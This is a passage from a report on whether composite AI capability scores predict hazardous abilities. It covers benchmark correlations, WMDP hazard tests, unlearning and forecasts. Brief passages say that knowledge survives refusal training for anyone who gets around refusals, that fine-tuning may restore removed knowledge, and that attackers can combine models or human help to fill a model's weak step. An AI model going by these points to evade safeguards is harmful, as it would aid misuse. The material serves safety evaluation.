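The index also correlates with a very different measure, the time horizon calculated by METR, an independent evaluator. METR times how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. Epoch AI notes that when the index was launched, a gain of five points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon. If that still holds, a rise of 14 points a year means the time horizon doubles about every four months.

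Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. Epoch AI compared 15 benchmarks, each pair of which had at least five models in common. The median rank correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. Epoch AI sees this as a sign of a common factor behind AI capabilities. Squaring the correlations gives 62% and 46%, so a benchmark in the same category is a noticeably better guide to how models will rank on another.

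Epoch AI warns that including models from a wide range of release dates inflates these correlations. The time-horizon results run from GPT-2 XL, from 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025. Fiction.liveBench, a test of understanding long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, so its correlations with other tests should be inflated less. Individual correlations are also uncertain when two tests share few models. With only five models in common, a correlation of 0.73 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.4 to 0.98.

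### Claudiness

If the index captured everything that benchmarks measure, the remaining variation in scores would be noise. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for structure in that variation with a principal component analysis, using benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The analysis needs a complete table, so Epoch AI estimated each missing score from the five most similar models, which probably makes the data look tidier than they are.

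The first component accounted for about half the variance, well below the 65% to 90% that most of the earlier factor analyses found. A likely reason is that these benchmarks are more varied, and include operating a computer, playing the factory-building game Factorio and answering questions about videos. All of the component's weights were positive, and the largest were fairly even, from 0.30 for the science questions of GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems.

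Epoch AI also describes a very good match between the scores that the index predicts and the scores that models get. This is compatible with the principal component analysis explaining only half the variance. A formula that accounts for the difficulty of each benchmark will predict many scores quite well, even if it is poor at predicting which model will do better. Principal component analysis compares models within each benchmark, so differences in difficulty between benchmarks don't raise the share of variance it explains. That share is therefore more relevant for judging whether one model is more dangerous than another.

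The second component was much smaller and only borderline significant when compared with random data. Its weights still form a pattern:

| Higher scores go with | Weight | Lower scores go with | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company (office work) | 0.42 | VideoMME (video) | −0.35 |
| OSUniverse (using a computer) | 0.37 | VPCT (visual physics) | −0.28 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 0.35 | FrontierMath, hardest tier | −0.26 |
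| Factorio | 0.33 | | |

A model with a high score is good at carrying out tasks with many steps and relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all Anthropic's Claude models and the five lowest-scoring were all OpenAI's, hence the nickname "Claudiness". Borderline significance is weak evidence on its own, but the analysis did not use information about who made each model, and a random pattern would be unlikely to put one company's models at the top and another's at the bottom. The later scores for software and mathematics also support this pattern.

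### One deep ability or many trained ones

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large first component. In the "deep" explanation, a single ability governs how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" explanation, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work to improve. They rise together because customers want models that can do everything, so developers pay for work on all of them.

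Some AI systems have had narrow skills and others broad ones. AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any human and could do nothing else. Early language models learned only to predict the next word of ordinary web text, but they beat specialised systems at many language tasks.

Benchmark scores look nearly the same under either explanation. Suppose that in the deep case each skill is the sum of a general ability with variance 3 and an unrelated part with variance 1. Any two skills then have a correlation of 3/(3+1) = 0.75. If the general ability is replaced by the developer's budget, spread evenly over unrelated skills and with the same variance, every correlation is still 0.75. Psychologists have the same problem with g, the general factor in intelligence tests, because several theories can explain the same correlations.

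Claudiness is a small piece of evidence for the contingent explanation. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, in which a model programs over many steps with little help, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. Developers also spend heavily on specialised training tasks for particular industries, which would be odd if any good training produced general ability. This spending isn't decisive evidence, because the specialised training might also carry over well to other work.

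Outsiders don't know what models saw in training, so they can't be sure which benchmarks test something unusual that no model has trained on. This makes it hard to check whether scores on such benchmarks correlate with the first component. Benchmarks that leading models fail also attract more attention than those they pass, which would make transfer between skills look rarer than it is.

The two explanations have different implications for an untested dangerous ability. Suppose a developer trains a model on mathematics and ordinary software until its index score rises by ten points, and nobody trains or tests it on growing viruses. If one deep ability underlies all these skills, the model's skill with viruses has probably improved too. A high index score would be a reason for concern even without a biology test, and a low score would be some reassurance. Developers could do little to hold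 back the dangerous skill while improving the others.

If abilities are separate, the ten points are almost no evidence of skill with viruses. A strong correlation among past models would only show that their developers had trained both skills, and it could vanish as soon as one developer trained only one of them. A model with a record score might be poor at the dangerous task because its developer left it out of training, while a mediocre model trained for the task might be excellent at it. Developers would have more control over the danger, but outsiders would learn much less about it from the index.

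The truth is probably between the two, with skills carrying over more to similar skills than to distant ones. If so, the index should predict a model's ability to attack software better than its ability to do laboratory work. Attacking software draws on programming, which every large developer teaches its models, whereas models can learn less about laboratory work from text and fewer customers ask for it. The index's predictions about attacking software are still imperfect, so the separate Cyber ECI is useful.

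### Specialists and models trained for the test

Epoch AI says that highly specialised models may get low scores "despite being very capable within their domain". The older coding models in its data appear to be examples. Alibaba's programming model CodeQwen1.5-7B scores 94, while its general model Qwen-7B, from seven months earlier, scores 106. The intervals overlap, so the gap may be partly noise, but even a real gap would not show that CodeQwen was worse at programming.

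Specializing doesn't always lower a model's score. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, sold for programming, set a record of 156 in February 2026 because it was also good at most other things. A narrow model built for one harmful purpose is a harder case. It might score low, or have no score at all if it has fewer than four usable results, so a rule based on index scores could miss it.

Training towards the benchmarks can also inflate index scores. Epoch AI reports some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively than others, so the true gap between open and closed models may be wider than the index shows. An evaluator who used the index to judge whether open-weight models had caught up with a dangerous closed one would tend to conclude too early that they had.

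### Whether a point is a unit of anything

In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in August 2026, Lewis (2026) accepts that the index can show which of two models is better but denies that it can show by how much. One degree on a thermometer is always the same amount of warming, but he argues that the index has equal steps only because of the formula Epoch AI chose.

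The spacing between capability scores depends mostly on the S-shaped curve. Under it, going from 85% to 95% on a benchmark takes about three times as much extra capability as going from 50% to 60%. With a straight line, both gains would take the same amount. Lewis notes that Ho and colleagues tried a straight line, cut off at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the scores just as well (an R² of 0.868, against 0.864 for the curve). So we can't tell from the data which spacing is right.

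He considers this a fairly minor problem, because models' index scores correlate at about 0.97 with their rank order and most charts would look similar under another curve. He worries more that the benchmarks change along with the models. Epoch AI finds that the leading score rose by 6 points a year before reasoning models arrived and 14 afterwards. But new benchmarks from 2024 onwards concentrated on mathematics, coding and problems with many steps, which are what reasoning models are trained for. Lewis estimates that these benchmarks also have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as the older ones. The index may therefore have tilted towards the new models' strengths, making improvement in those areas look like faster general progress.

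METR's time horizon shows a similar acceleration, but it may not be independent support. Lewis thinks it may have the same fault, because METR also joined a set of short, easy tasks to a set of longer ones that separate models more sharply. He calls his analysis far from conclusive, and the same data would appear if progress had sped up and the index had measured it correctly.

Epoch AI says the scale is linear, so in theory a jump from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about need not rise linearly with the index. For example, if every five points double the time horizon, going from 130 to 150 multiplies it by 16, and so does going from 150 to 170. Measured in hours, the second step is 16 times as large as the first. On the index, the two steps are equal, and no benchmark result can show whether hours or index points describe the progress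 better.

Some readers replied that people who work on these metrics already agree with most of the post. Another pointed out that even temperature was hard to put on a scale, and that engineers manage by asking narrower questions, such as how likely a model is to help a terrorist produce a new virus.

Lewis seems right about the units, but how much that matters depends on the use. A rule that every model above 165 must take a full set of danger tests depends only on the order of the models, which stays the same under any change of scale. A forecast for the next few months is also fairly safe, since a smooth curve is nearly straight over a short distance. The units matter much more for claims that AI is improving twice as fast as it was three years ago. They also matter much more for any attempt to convert index points into an amount of danger, because a dangerous ability might rise slowly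 over twenty points and then sharply over the next five.

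## Hazard benchmarks compared with a general capability score

The best evidence that composite scores can predict dangerous abilities comes from tests of hazardous knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), which still uses the benchmark, describes a slightly smaller version with about 1,270 questions on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

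A public test can't contain instructions for making a weapon, so the WMDP questions cover knowledge that leads up to, is closely related to or forms part of the dangerous kind. To check whether these questions are a good substitute, Li and colleagues tested two models on 122 biology questions they had judged too sensitive to publish. The models scored about as well on these as on the public questions, both before and after the researchers removed hazardous knowledge from the models. This result is encouraging, but two models are a very small sample.

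Li and colleagues think a low WMDP score probably means that a model lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. They are more careful about high scores, because a model may know the facts and still be unable to combine them into the steps needed to make a weapon.

### Correlations across 46 models

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines how closely safety benchmarks follow general ability. The title refers to passing off gains in capability as gains in safety. The researchers collected scores on 14 general benchmarks for 24 base models, which have only learned to predict text, and 22 chat models. They combined these into a single capabilities score, using the first principal component of the benchmarks' rank correlations. This score accounted for 72% of the variance in ranks among base models and 71% among chat models.

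More capable models answer more WMDP questions about weapons correctly, even though the capabilities score has a strong negative correlation with all three parts of the benchmark. The correlation is negative because Ren and colleagues scored every test so that a higher score means a safer model, and each correct answer on WMDP lowers that score. A correlation of −0.87 therefore means that accuracy on the questions has a correlation of +0.87 with general ability.

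| Test (higher score = safer) | Base models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | −0.91 | −0.87 |
| WMDP chemistry | −0.88 | −0.86 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | −0.86 | −0.87 |
| CyberSecEval 2: exploiting software flaws | −0.31 | −0.49 |
| CyberSecEval 2: refusing to help with cyberattacks | −0.25 | 0.55 |
| HarmBench: refusing biological and chemical requests | −0.54 | −0.04 |

Another version of the paper, also called *Safetywashing* (2024), gives similar figures of −0.875 for biology, −0.811 for chemistry and −0.860 for cybersecurity.

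These correlations are strong. With a correlation of 0.87, the composite explains 76% of the variance in hazardous knowledge, and the residual has a standard deviation of 0.49. A model's general score alone is therefore enough for a decent estimate of its WMDP score. The sample of 22 chat models gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.71 to 0.94, so the relationship is unlikely to be due to chance.

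The composite was much worse at predicting how well models exploit software flaws, the one test in the table that requires a model to carry out part of an attack. Among chat models the correlation was 0.49 after reversing the sign, with an interval from about 0.09 to 0.76. General ability therefore predicted what the models knew about hacking better than how well they could do it. Some of the difference may come from the test. If nearly all these models were bad at exploitation, their scores would have varied little, leaving little for a composite to predict. Ren and colleagues also warn that a low correlation can mean a test is too crude to register small changes.

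The two refusal tests measure whether a model complies with a harmful request, which depends on its training as well as its ability. More capable base models tended to give more harmful answers. Among chat models, this correlation nearly disappeared for biological and chemical requests and reversed for cyberattacks. The WMDP correlations were nearly the same in both groups, which suggests that training a model to refuse doesn't remove its knowledge, so anyone who gets around the refusals can still use it.

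### Predicting agents from simpler tests

Hazardous knowledge is easier to test than the ability to act on it, so it would be useful if general scores could predict how well models perform as agents, which work through a task over many steps. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) presents a way to do this without training any models. It uses the standard benchmark scores of 77 existing base models from 21 families, whereas an ordinary scaling law comes from training one family of models at several sizes.

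The first principal component explained nearly 80% of the variance in those scores, and the first three explained about 97%. The method keeps all three. If S₁, S₂ and S₃ are a model's positions on them, its predicted score on a new task is

h / (1 + e^−(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α))

where h is the highest score the curve allows. The researchers estimate the β's and α from weaker models and then predict the scores of stronger ones. (This is the method that Kearns compared with the structured capabilities model.)

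The method worked on several tasks that other researchers had called emergent because models seemed to acquire them suddenly, such as three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words. Plotting many models showed that the apparent jump was a steep but smooth curve. Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas in May 2024. That September, they checked them against 20 newer models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and the predictions held up. This is a stronger test than most in this field because nobody could have adjusted the formulas to fit models that didn't exist yet.

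For agents, the researchers used two collections of varied tasks and held out the best 10% of models on each. The formula accurately predicted the results of GPT-4 and Claude 2 from models more than ten points weaker. But there were only three predictions, two for GPT-4 and one for Claude 2, and neither collection was designed to measure a dangerous ability. The fitted formulas also weighted programming heavily. Two models with the same general score but different coding skills would therefore get different forecasts, so the result supports using a short profile at least as much as using one number.

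### Forecasting a year ahead

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast the best score any model would reach by a given date. They used a straight line to predict the leading general score from the release date, then an S-shaped curve to predict the benchmark result from that general score.

They first tested the parts on 38 older models, fitting each curve to earlier models and checking it against later ones. The best of the four predictors was a composite, the model's first principal component, calculated without the target benchmark. It predicted the model's score on that benchmark with a typical error of 6.8 percentage points, compared with 8.0 for the model's Chatbot Arena rating, 10.2 for its training compute and 14.6 for its release date alone.

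Forecasting the leading score from a date is harder because the general score must be forecast too. Forecasting the principal component first, then using it to predict the leading score, gave a typical error of 8.2 points. The error was 9.5 points with the Arena rating instead, and 12.5 points when the leading score was forecast directly from the date. Pimpale and colleagues used the Arena rating for their published forecasts because almost every leading model had one. They made separate forecasts for models in a simple set-up and for models with the best publicly known tools and prompts.

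| Forecast for January 2026 | Simple set-up | Best public set-up |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering, experts = 1) | 0.73 | no forecast |

The software forecast was close. Anthropic reported 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, six points below the higher forecast for January 2026. Hacking scores rose faster than expected. Anthropic reported 76.5% on Cybench for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, with ten attempts at each challenge. Pimpale and colleagues expected the best score to reach 90% in December 2026, and a curve through their two figures passes 76.5% at about the end of April 2026, seven months after Anthropic reported that score.

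Neither result discredits the method. The Cybench score is about 11 points above the January forecast, only slightly more than the typical forecast error, and the ten attempts account for some of the gap. Pimpale and colleagues had also warned that their forecasts might underestimate the pace of progress because their data came almost entirely from models made before reasoning training. But their 95% interval for reaching 90% on Cybench ran from April 2026 to April 2029. A company deciding when to have its safeguards ready would learn little from that three-year range except that the date could be fairly soon.

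The British government's AI Security Institute measures the length of the hacking tasks that leading models can complete on their own. In 2026 it reported that this length was doubling every few months, that the doubling had sped up, and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends. It had based those trends on cyber results, not a composite score, so even forecasts based on direct measurements of the dangerous ability underestimated its growth.

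The institute's wider testing supports the idea that abilities rise together. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* (2025) describes two years of tests on leading models in areas including cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reports rapid improvement in every area tested. In cybersecurity, models went from completing just over 10% of apprentice-level tasks in early 2024 to completing half. Someone who followed only a general index over those two years would have correctly expected models to get better at hacking. But much of this agreement arises because newer models tend to score higher on both kinds of test, so it gives little help in choosing between two models released in the same month.

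### Models of similar strength

Ren and colleagues studied models with 0.5 to 180 billion parameters. As with the factor analyses, correlations found across such different models shrink when only models of similar strength are compared, an effect called restriction of range.

The earlier residual formula, H = rG + √(1 − r²) · E, shows how large the effect is, with H now standing for hazardous ability. In a group of similar models, the composite G has a standard deviation of u, which is less than 1. The part of H that the composite predicts then has variance r²u², while the residual still has variance 1 − r². The correlation within the group is

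ru / √(r²u² + 1 − r²)

When r is 0.87, halving the spread of G lowers the correlation to 0.435 / √(0.189 + 0.243), or 0.66. The last column of the table gives the probability that, of two models picked at random from the group, the one with the higher composite also has the greater hazardous ability, assuming both abilities follow a normal distribution.

| Spread of composite scores (all models = 1) | Correlation with hazardous ability | Higher composite also means greater hazardous ability |
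|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 84% |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 73% |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 63% |
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 56% |

The last row most closely matches the situation at the frontier. In August 2026, the top four models on the Epoch Capabilities Index were within 1.5 points of one another, on a scale that spans at least 80 points. Using their index scores to rank those four by danger would be only slightly better than ranking them at random.

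The composite predicts a single model's hazardous ability equally well in every row, with a residual standard deviation of 0.49. It is therefore as accurate at the frontier as anywhere else, provided that the relationship holds there. Ren and colleagues' correlations can't confirm that it does, because they come from open models, and GPT-4o scored well above all the open chat models in the sample on the general benchmarks.

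Their data contain a rough check on what happens among comparable models. *Safetywashing* also reports how closely WMDP results follow the computing power used in training. With the signs reversed, the correlations are 0.911 for biology, 0.830 for chemistry and 0.857 for cybersecurity. Computing power therefore predicted hazardous knowledge about as well as the capabilities score did, and slightly better in biology. Computing power and the capabilities score correlate with each other at about 0.96. For biology, the correlation that remains between models trained with equal computing power is

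(0.875 − 0.96 × 0.911) / √((1 − 0.96²)(1 − 0.911²))

which is almost exactly zero. The same calculation gives about 0.1 for chemistry and 0.3 for cybersecurity. With so few models, each figure could easily be wrong by 0.4, and small changes in the 0.96 move them too. Still, they are a reason to doubt that the composite told these models apart by anything much besides scale.

### Questions in the same format

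WMDP resembles the tests that make up the capabilities score. Nine of those fourteen tests are multiple-choice, and one of the nine, MMLU, has the same four-option format as WMDP. A model that is good at eliminating unlikely options will do well on both WMDP and MMLU, regardless of how much it knows about viruses.

The shared multiple-choice format probably doesn't explain much of the correlation. If skill at choosing between options accounted for 30% of the variance in both the composite and WMDP, and was unrelated to the rest, the correlation between the remaining parts would still be (0.87 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30), or about 0.81.

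Shared content is a bigger concern. MMLU also has questions on virology and computer security. When Li and colleagues removed hazardous knowledge from a model, its scores on these two subjects fell sharply as well, while its scores on college biology and computer science held up. The composite and the hazard test therefore depend partly on the same facts. This overlap helps the composite predict a WMDP score, but it is little evidence that the composite can predict abilities no exam covers, such as noticing why an experiment has failed.

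A weak link between hazardous knowledge and real harm would make the composite a worse predictor of harm than of knowledge. Suppose the composite correlates at 0.87 with hazardous knowledge, and that knowledge correlates at 0.6, an invented figure, with the help a model could give an attacker. If knowledge were the only route from general ability to harm, the composite would correlate with that help at 0.87 × 0.6, or about 0.52. That assumption is too pessimistic about the composite, which also partly measures reasoning. Replacing the invented figure with a real one requires experiments with people, such as the laboratory trials in biology.

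### Removing the knowledge on purpose

Developers can also deliberately separate hazardous ability from general ability. Li and colleagues did this with unlearning, further training that removes selected knowledge from a finished model. They recorded the model's internal activity when a prompt described it as a novice in a hazardous subject and when a prompt described it as an expert. The difference gave them a direction that represents not knowing the subject. They then trained the model to shift its activity in that direction whenever it read hazardous text, and to keep its activity unchanged on ordinary encyclopaedia articles.

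| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 65.5% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Zephyr-7B after removal | 29.3% | 24.9% | 57.0% |
| Yi-34B | 76.3% | 45.8% | 72.9% |
| Yi-34B after removal | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.0% |

Scores on hazardous knowledge fell almost to chance, while scores on general knowledge hardly changed. A straight line through the two original models predicts that a model with 69.0% on MMLU will score about 73% on hazardous biology. The altered Yi-34B scored 31%, about 42 points lower. Two models are too few to fit a reliable line, but any plausible line would still predict a score far above 31%.

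The hazardous knowledge also seemed hard to recover. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the altered models' internal activity, and these picked out the right answers only slightly more often than chance. An automated attack that needed fewer than 50 steps to get an answer from the original Yi-34B failed after 2,500 steps on the altered version. However, the attack used only one question from each field, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that users who can fine-tune a model may be able to restore the knowledge. Restoring it need not raise the model's general score noticeably, so a composite score could fail to reflect either the loss of a dangerous ability or its return.

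If more developers start removing hazardous knowledge, the correlation across models will fall. Suppose a random half of them do, and each removal lowers hazardous ability by two standard deviations. The variance of hazardous ability then doubles, and the correlation drops from 0.87 to 0.87/√2, or 0.62. The correlation could fall much further if developers remove hazardous knowledge only from their strongest models, which worry them most.

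Li and colleagues suggest that a company could offer the altered version of a model to the public and keep the original for approved users such as virologists and security researchers. The two versions of Yi-34B would differ by 4 points on MMLU and 45 points on hazardous biology.

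## Measuring unevenness, and when one strong ability matters more than the average

Since a general score can hide a dangerous skill, evaluators could publish a second number that measures how uneven a model's abilities are. Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) propose one in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*. They measure unevenness relative to human performance, so a model that beats people by the same margin at everything counts as perfectly even.

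### The jaggedness profile and index

The first step is to put every task on a human scale. If a model scores x on a task where people average μ with a standard deviation of σ, its standardised score is

z = max(−C, min(C, (x − μ) / σ))

The limit C, which Morris and colleagues set at 3 as an example, clips extreme values. It stops one vastly superhuman skill from swamping the rest, and it avoids infinite scores on tasks that no person can do. The list of a model's z-scores is its jaggedness profile. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of that list:

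J = √( (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² )

where N is the number of tasks and z̄ is the average z-score. J is zero for a smooth profile and cannot exceed C.

Morris and colleagues illustrate the method with two versions of Google's Gemini, using the ARC-AGI-1 visual puzzles and AIME 2025. AIME is a mathematics competition for strong American school students, and it is marked out of 15.

| | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
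|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 (z = 1.99) | 14.25 (z = 2.29) |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8 points | 41% (z = −1.02) | 75% (z = 0.47) |
| Average z | | | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| J | | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

With two tasks, J is half the distance between the z-scores, so for Gemini 2.5 Pro it is (1.99 + 1.02) / 2, or 1.50. The newer model is better overall, and its abilities are more even because it improved much more at the puzzles than at mathematics.

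Gemini had little room to improve at mathematics. A perfect AIME score gives a z of only 2.50, so the most Gemini could have gained on that test was 0.51, compared with 2.59 on the puzzles. A model with perfect scores on both tests would have a J of 0.47, so some of the smoothing comes from the tests.

J also depends on the human comparison group. The AIME average comes from people who are good at mathematics, whereas the puzzle average comes from a broader group. If ordinary adults were the standard for both, Gemini's mathematics scores would probably reach the limit of 3, and J would be about 2.0 for the older model and 1.3 for the newer one. Morris and colleagues offer the figures only to show how the method works, and leave real measurements to later research. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) likewise describes the systematic study of jaggedness as being at an early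 stage.

A different choice of skills can reverse the trend. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as matching the range and skill of a well-educated adult. It uses ten abilities based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of human intelligence, each scored out of ten.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
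| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The standard deviation of these ten scores rose from 2.7 points for GPT-4 to 3.1 for GPT-5. By this measure, OpenAI's models became slightly more uneven as they improved, because they gained a lot in some abilities and nothing in others.

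The profile in *A Definition of AGI* is better at showing weaknesses than exceptional strengths. GPT-5 already has all ten points for mathematics, so a later model can't score higher, however much better than people it becomes. Hendrycks and colleagues also deliberately leave out specialised professional know-how, which excludes many dangerous abilities. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) would instead report the percentage of a human sample that a model beats on each of ten faculties. This measure has a similar ceiling, since a model that beats everybody by any margin gets 100%.

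Composite scores work better when all models are uneven in the same way. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) found that the systems it tested came close to this, with broadly similar strengths and weaknesses across eight abilities and differences mainly in overall level. Language and factual memory were among the strongest abilities, and planning was among the weakest. But these abilities are very broad, so the average for one could hide unusual strength in a narrow skill, such as finding software flaws.

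### General ability as a warning of spikes

Morris and colleagues think evaluators should track both the spikes in a model's profile and the general level beneath them, which they call the floor. In their view, a rising floor makes dangerous spikes more likely because specialised abilities have more to build on. They add that complex catastrophic acts, such as planning a biological attack, usually require reasoning, coding and specialist knowledge together, so a model with a very low floor is unlikely to do much harm even if it has a few strong skills.

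They give no data on whether a rising floor precedes spikes. A weaker version of the claim follows from the residual formula given earlier. At a correlation of 0.9, a model one standard deviation above average in general ability has an 8% chance of exceeding the threshold, while a model of average ability has about a 0.03% chance. The more capable model is no more likely to have a spike, but it needs a much smaller one to become dangerous.

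The floor therefore gives some warning that a dangerous level is getting closer, but little indication of which skill will reach it first. Morris and colleagues accept that a spike could surprise people who watched only the floor.

Changes in J are harder to interpret. Morris and colleagues suggest that a large change may be an early sign of safety problems, since a sharp rise means that the gap between some skills and others is widening. They also suggest that when a model's weakest skills improve and become more even, it may be acquiring the broad competence to carry out complex plans. Because either a rise or a fall in J can be concerning, an evaluator has to look at the profile to find out what changed.

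### What J leaves out

J doesn't depend on which skill is strong. For example, suppose the first of four skills is breaking into computer systems and the other three are harmless. A model with the profile (2.5, 0, 0, −0.5) and a model with the profile (−0.5, 0, 0, 2.5) both have an average of 0.5 and a J of 1.17, but only the first model is unusually good at breaking into computer systems.

Adding more tasks makes a single spike harder to see. If a model scores s on one task and zero on all the others, then

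J = s√(N − 1) / N

A spike of 3 gives a J of 0.90 in a profile of ten tasks but 0.30 in a profile of a hundred. A developer who tests more skills is more likely to include the dangerous one, but that skill will affect J less.

The average and J together do put an upper limit on the tested z-scores. None can be higher than

z̄ + J√(N − 1)

For the two four-skill models, this limit is 2.53, close to the actual spike of 2.5. The limit soon becomes too loose to be useful as tasks are added. With twenty tasks, one score can still reach 2.6 when the average is zero and J is just 0.6. The limit also applies only to clipped scores, so an ability could rise from 3 to 8 standard deviations above the human average without changing J or the model's average score.

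Publishing the whole profile avoids most of these problems, as long as it includes the right skills. Morris and colleagues describe three ways to choose them. A list of cognitive abilities, such as memory and reasoning, is short enough to publish with every model, but it may omit skills that people don't have. A list of practical skills is easier to interpret but could have thousands of entries. A list based on how people use models would show economic effects, but only after they had begun. Practical skills seem the best choice for dangerous abilities, because evaluators can list the ones that worry them.

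### One strong skill or a chain of steps

The danger of an uneven profile depends on how many abilities a harm requires. A single-skill threat requires only one strong ability. Morris and colleagues mention a possible example, in which a sudden improvement at finding software flaws exposes power grids or banks before defenders are ready. A multi-step threat requires several abilities in sequence, so a weakness in any one of them can block it.

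Two models attempt a five-step task. The table gives each model's probability of success at each step, and the last column assumes that the steps are independent.

| | Steps 1 to 4 | Step 5 | Average | Completes all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even model | 0.78 each | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78⁵ = 29% |
| Uneven model | 0.95 each | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.95⁴ × 0.10 = 8% |

The two models have the same average, but the even model is more than three times as likely to finish. If one of the first four skills is enough to cause harm, the uneven model is more dangerous, because it fails at that skill one time in twenty, while the even model fails more than one time in five.

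The steps may not be independent, because a model that understands the first is more likely to manage the second. This raises the chance of finishing, but never above the chance of passing the step the model is worst at, which is 10% for the uneven model working on its own.

An average score is more useful for ruling out multi-step threats than single-skill ones. If a model's average success rate over n independent steps is a, its chance of completing all of them is at most aⁿ, which it reaches only if it is equally good at every step. With an average of 0.5 over five steps, that chance is at most about 3%. But a model with an average of only 0.2 over five skills could be perfect at one and fail completely at the other four, so that average doesn't rule out a single-skill threat.

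This reasoning works only if the average covers the steps that the harm requires. Evaluators may be wrong about which steps those are, and such mistakes are more serious when a model's skills are uneven. They may believe that a model's poor planning makes it safe when an attacker has found a route that needs no planning. They may also worry about a strong skill when another step, which nobody has tested, blocks the attack.

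### Filling the weak step

The 8% figure assumes that the uneven model works alone and gets one attempt at each step. Morris and colleagues note that a very uneven system may depend on people to do what it does badly, which they think lowers the risk that it escapes human control. This dependence protects much less against misuse, because the person helping the system may be the attacker.

If a person who succeeds 90% of the time takes over the fifth step, the uneven model and its helper complete the task 0.95⁴ × 0.90, or 73%, of the time. The same helper raises the even model's chance only from 29% to 33%. The helper need not be an expert, because anyone who can do the fifth step about 36% of the time makes the uneven model the more dangerous of the two.

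A second model can also make up for the first one's weak step. Suppose the second model is good at the fifth step but bad at the second, and each model has an 8% chance of finishing alone. An attacker who uses whichever model is better at each step will finish 0.95⁵, or 77%, of the time. An evaluator who tested the two models separately would miss this higher success rate.

Repeated attempts also help if the attacker can tell when a step has failed and can try again. Ten independent attempts at a step with a 10% success rate will produce at least one success 65% of the time, raising the uneven model's chance of finishing the whole task to 53%. Software can also fill some gaps. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, but a program that saves notes and gives them back to the model can do part of that work, so the score doesn't necessarily rule out projects lasting several weeks.

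Help of this kind can make a multi-step threat depend on a single skill of the model. A group that succeeds at four of five steps 90% of the time each, but at the fifth only 5% of the time, has a 3% chance of completing all five. If a model does the fifth step for the group and succeeds 95% of the time, the chance rises to 62%. The model can be poor at the other four steps without changing this result, because the group does them itself.

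Morris and colleagues make a similar point about AI research. Much of the work in machine learning is engineering, so a model that is excellent at coding could speed up research even if it has few good ideas and relies on human researchers for them. The size of the speedup depends on whether the model is strong at the steps that are holding the researchers back.

People who know a model's strengths can get more from it than its average suggests. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) illustrates this with a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 metres, which are safe, and 8 metres, which are dangerous. The average span is 5 metres, but somebody walking across spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance is 6.8 metres. Similarly, people who pick tasks without knowing where a model is weak will run into its weaknesses more often than its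 average implies. People who know where it is strong can keep to the tasks it does well, as a walker who could see the bridge's supports would use only the short spans.

Gans writes about ordinary customers deciding whether to use AI, but the argument applies equally to attackers, who need an AI system to be reliable only at the tasks they give it. In Gans's economic model, scaling up an AI system is like adding supports to a bridge. Doubling the number of supports cuts the spans to 1 and 4 metres, which makes the bridge safer overall, but the long spans are still four times the length of the short ones. Because the model is theoretical, it shows only that progress need not remove unevenness, and real AI systems could still become more even.

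### Matching a model's abilities to a task's demands

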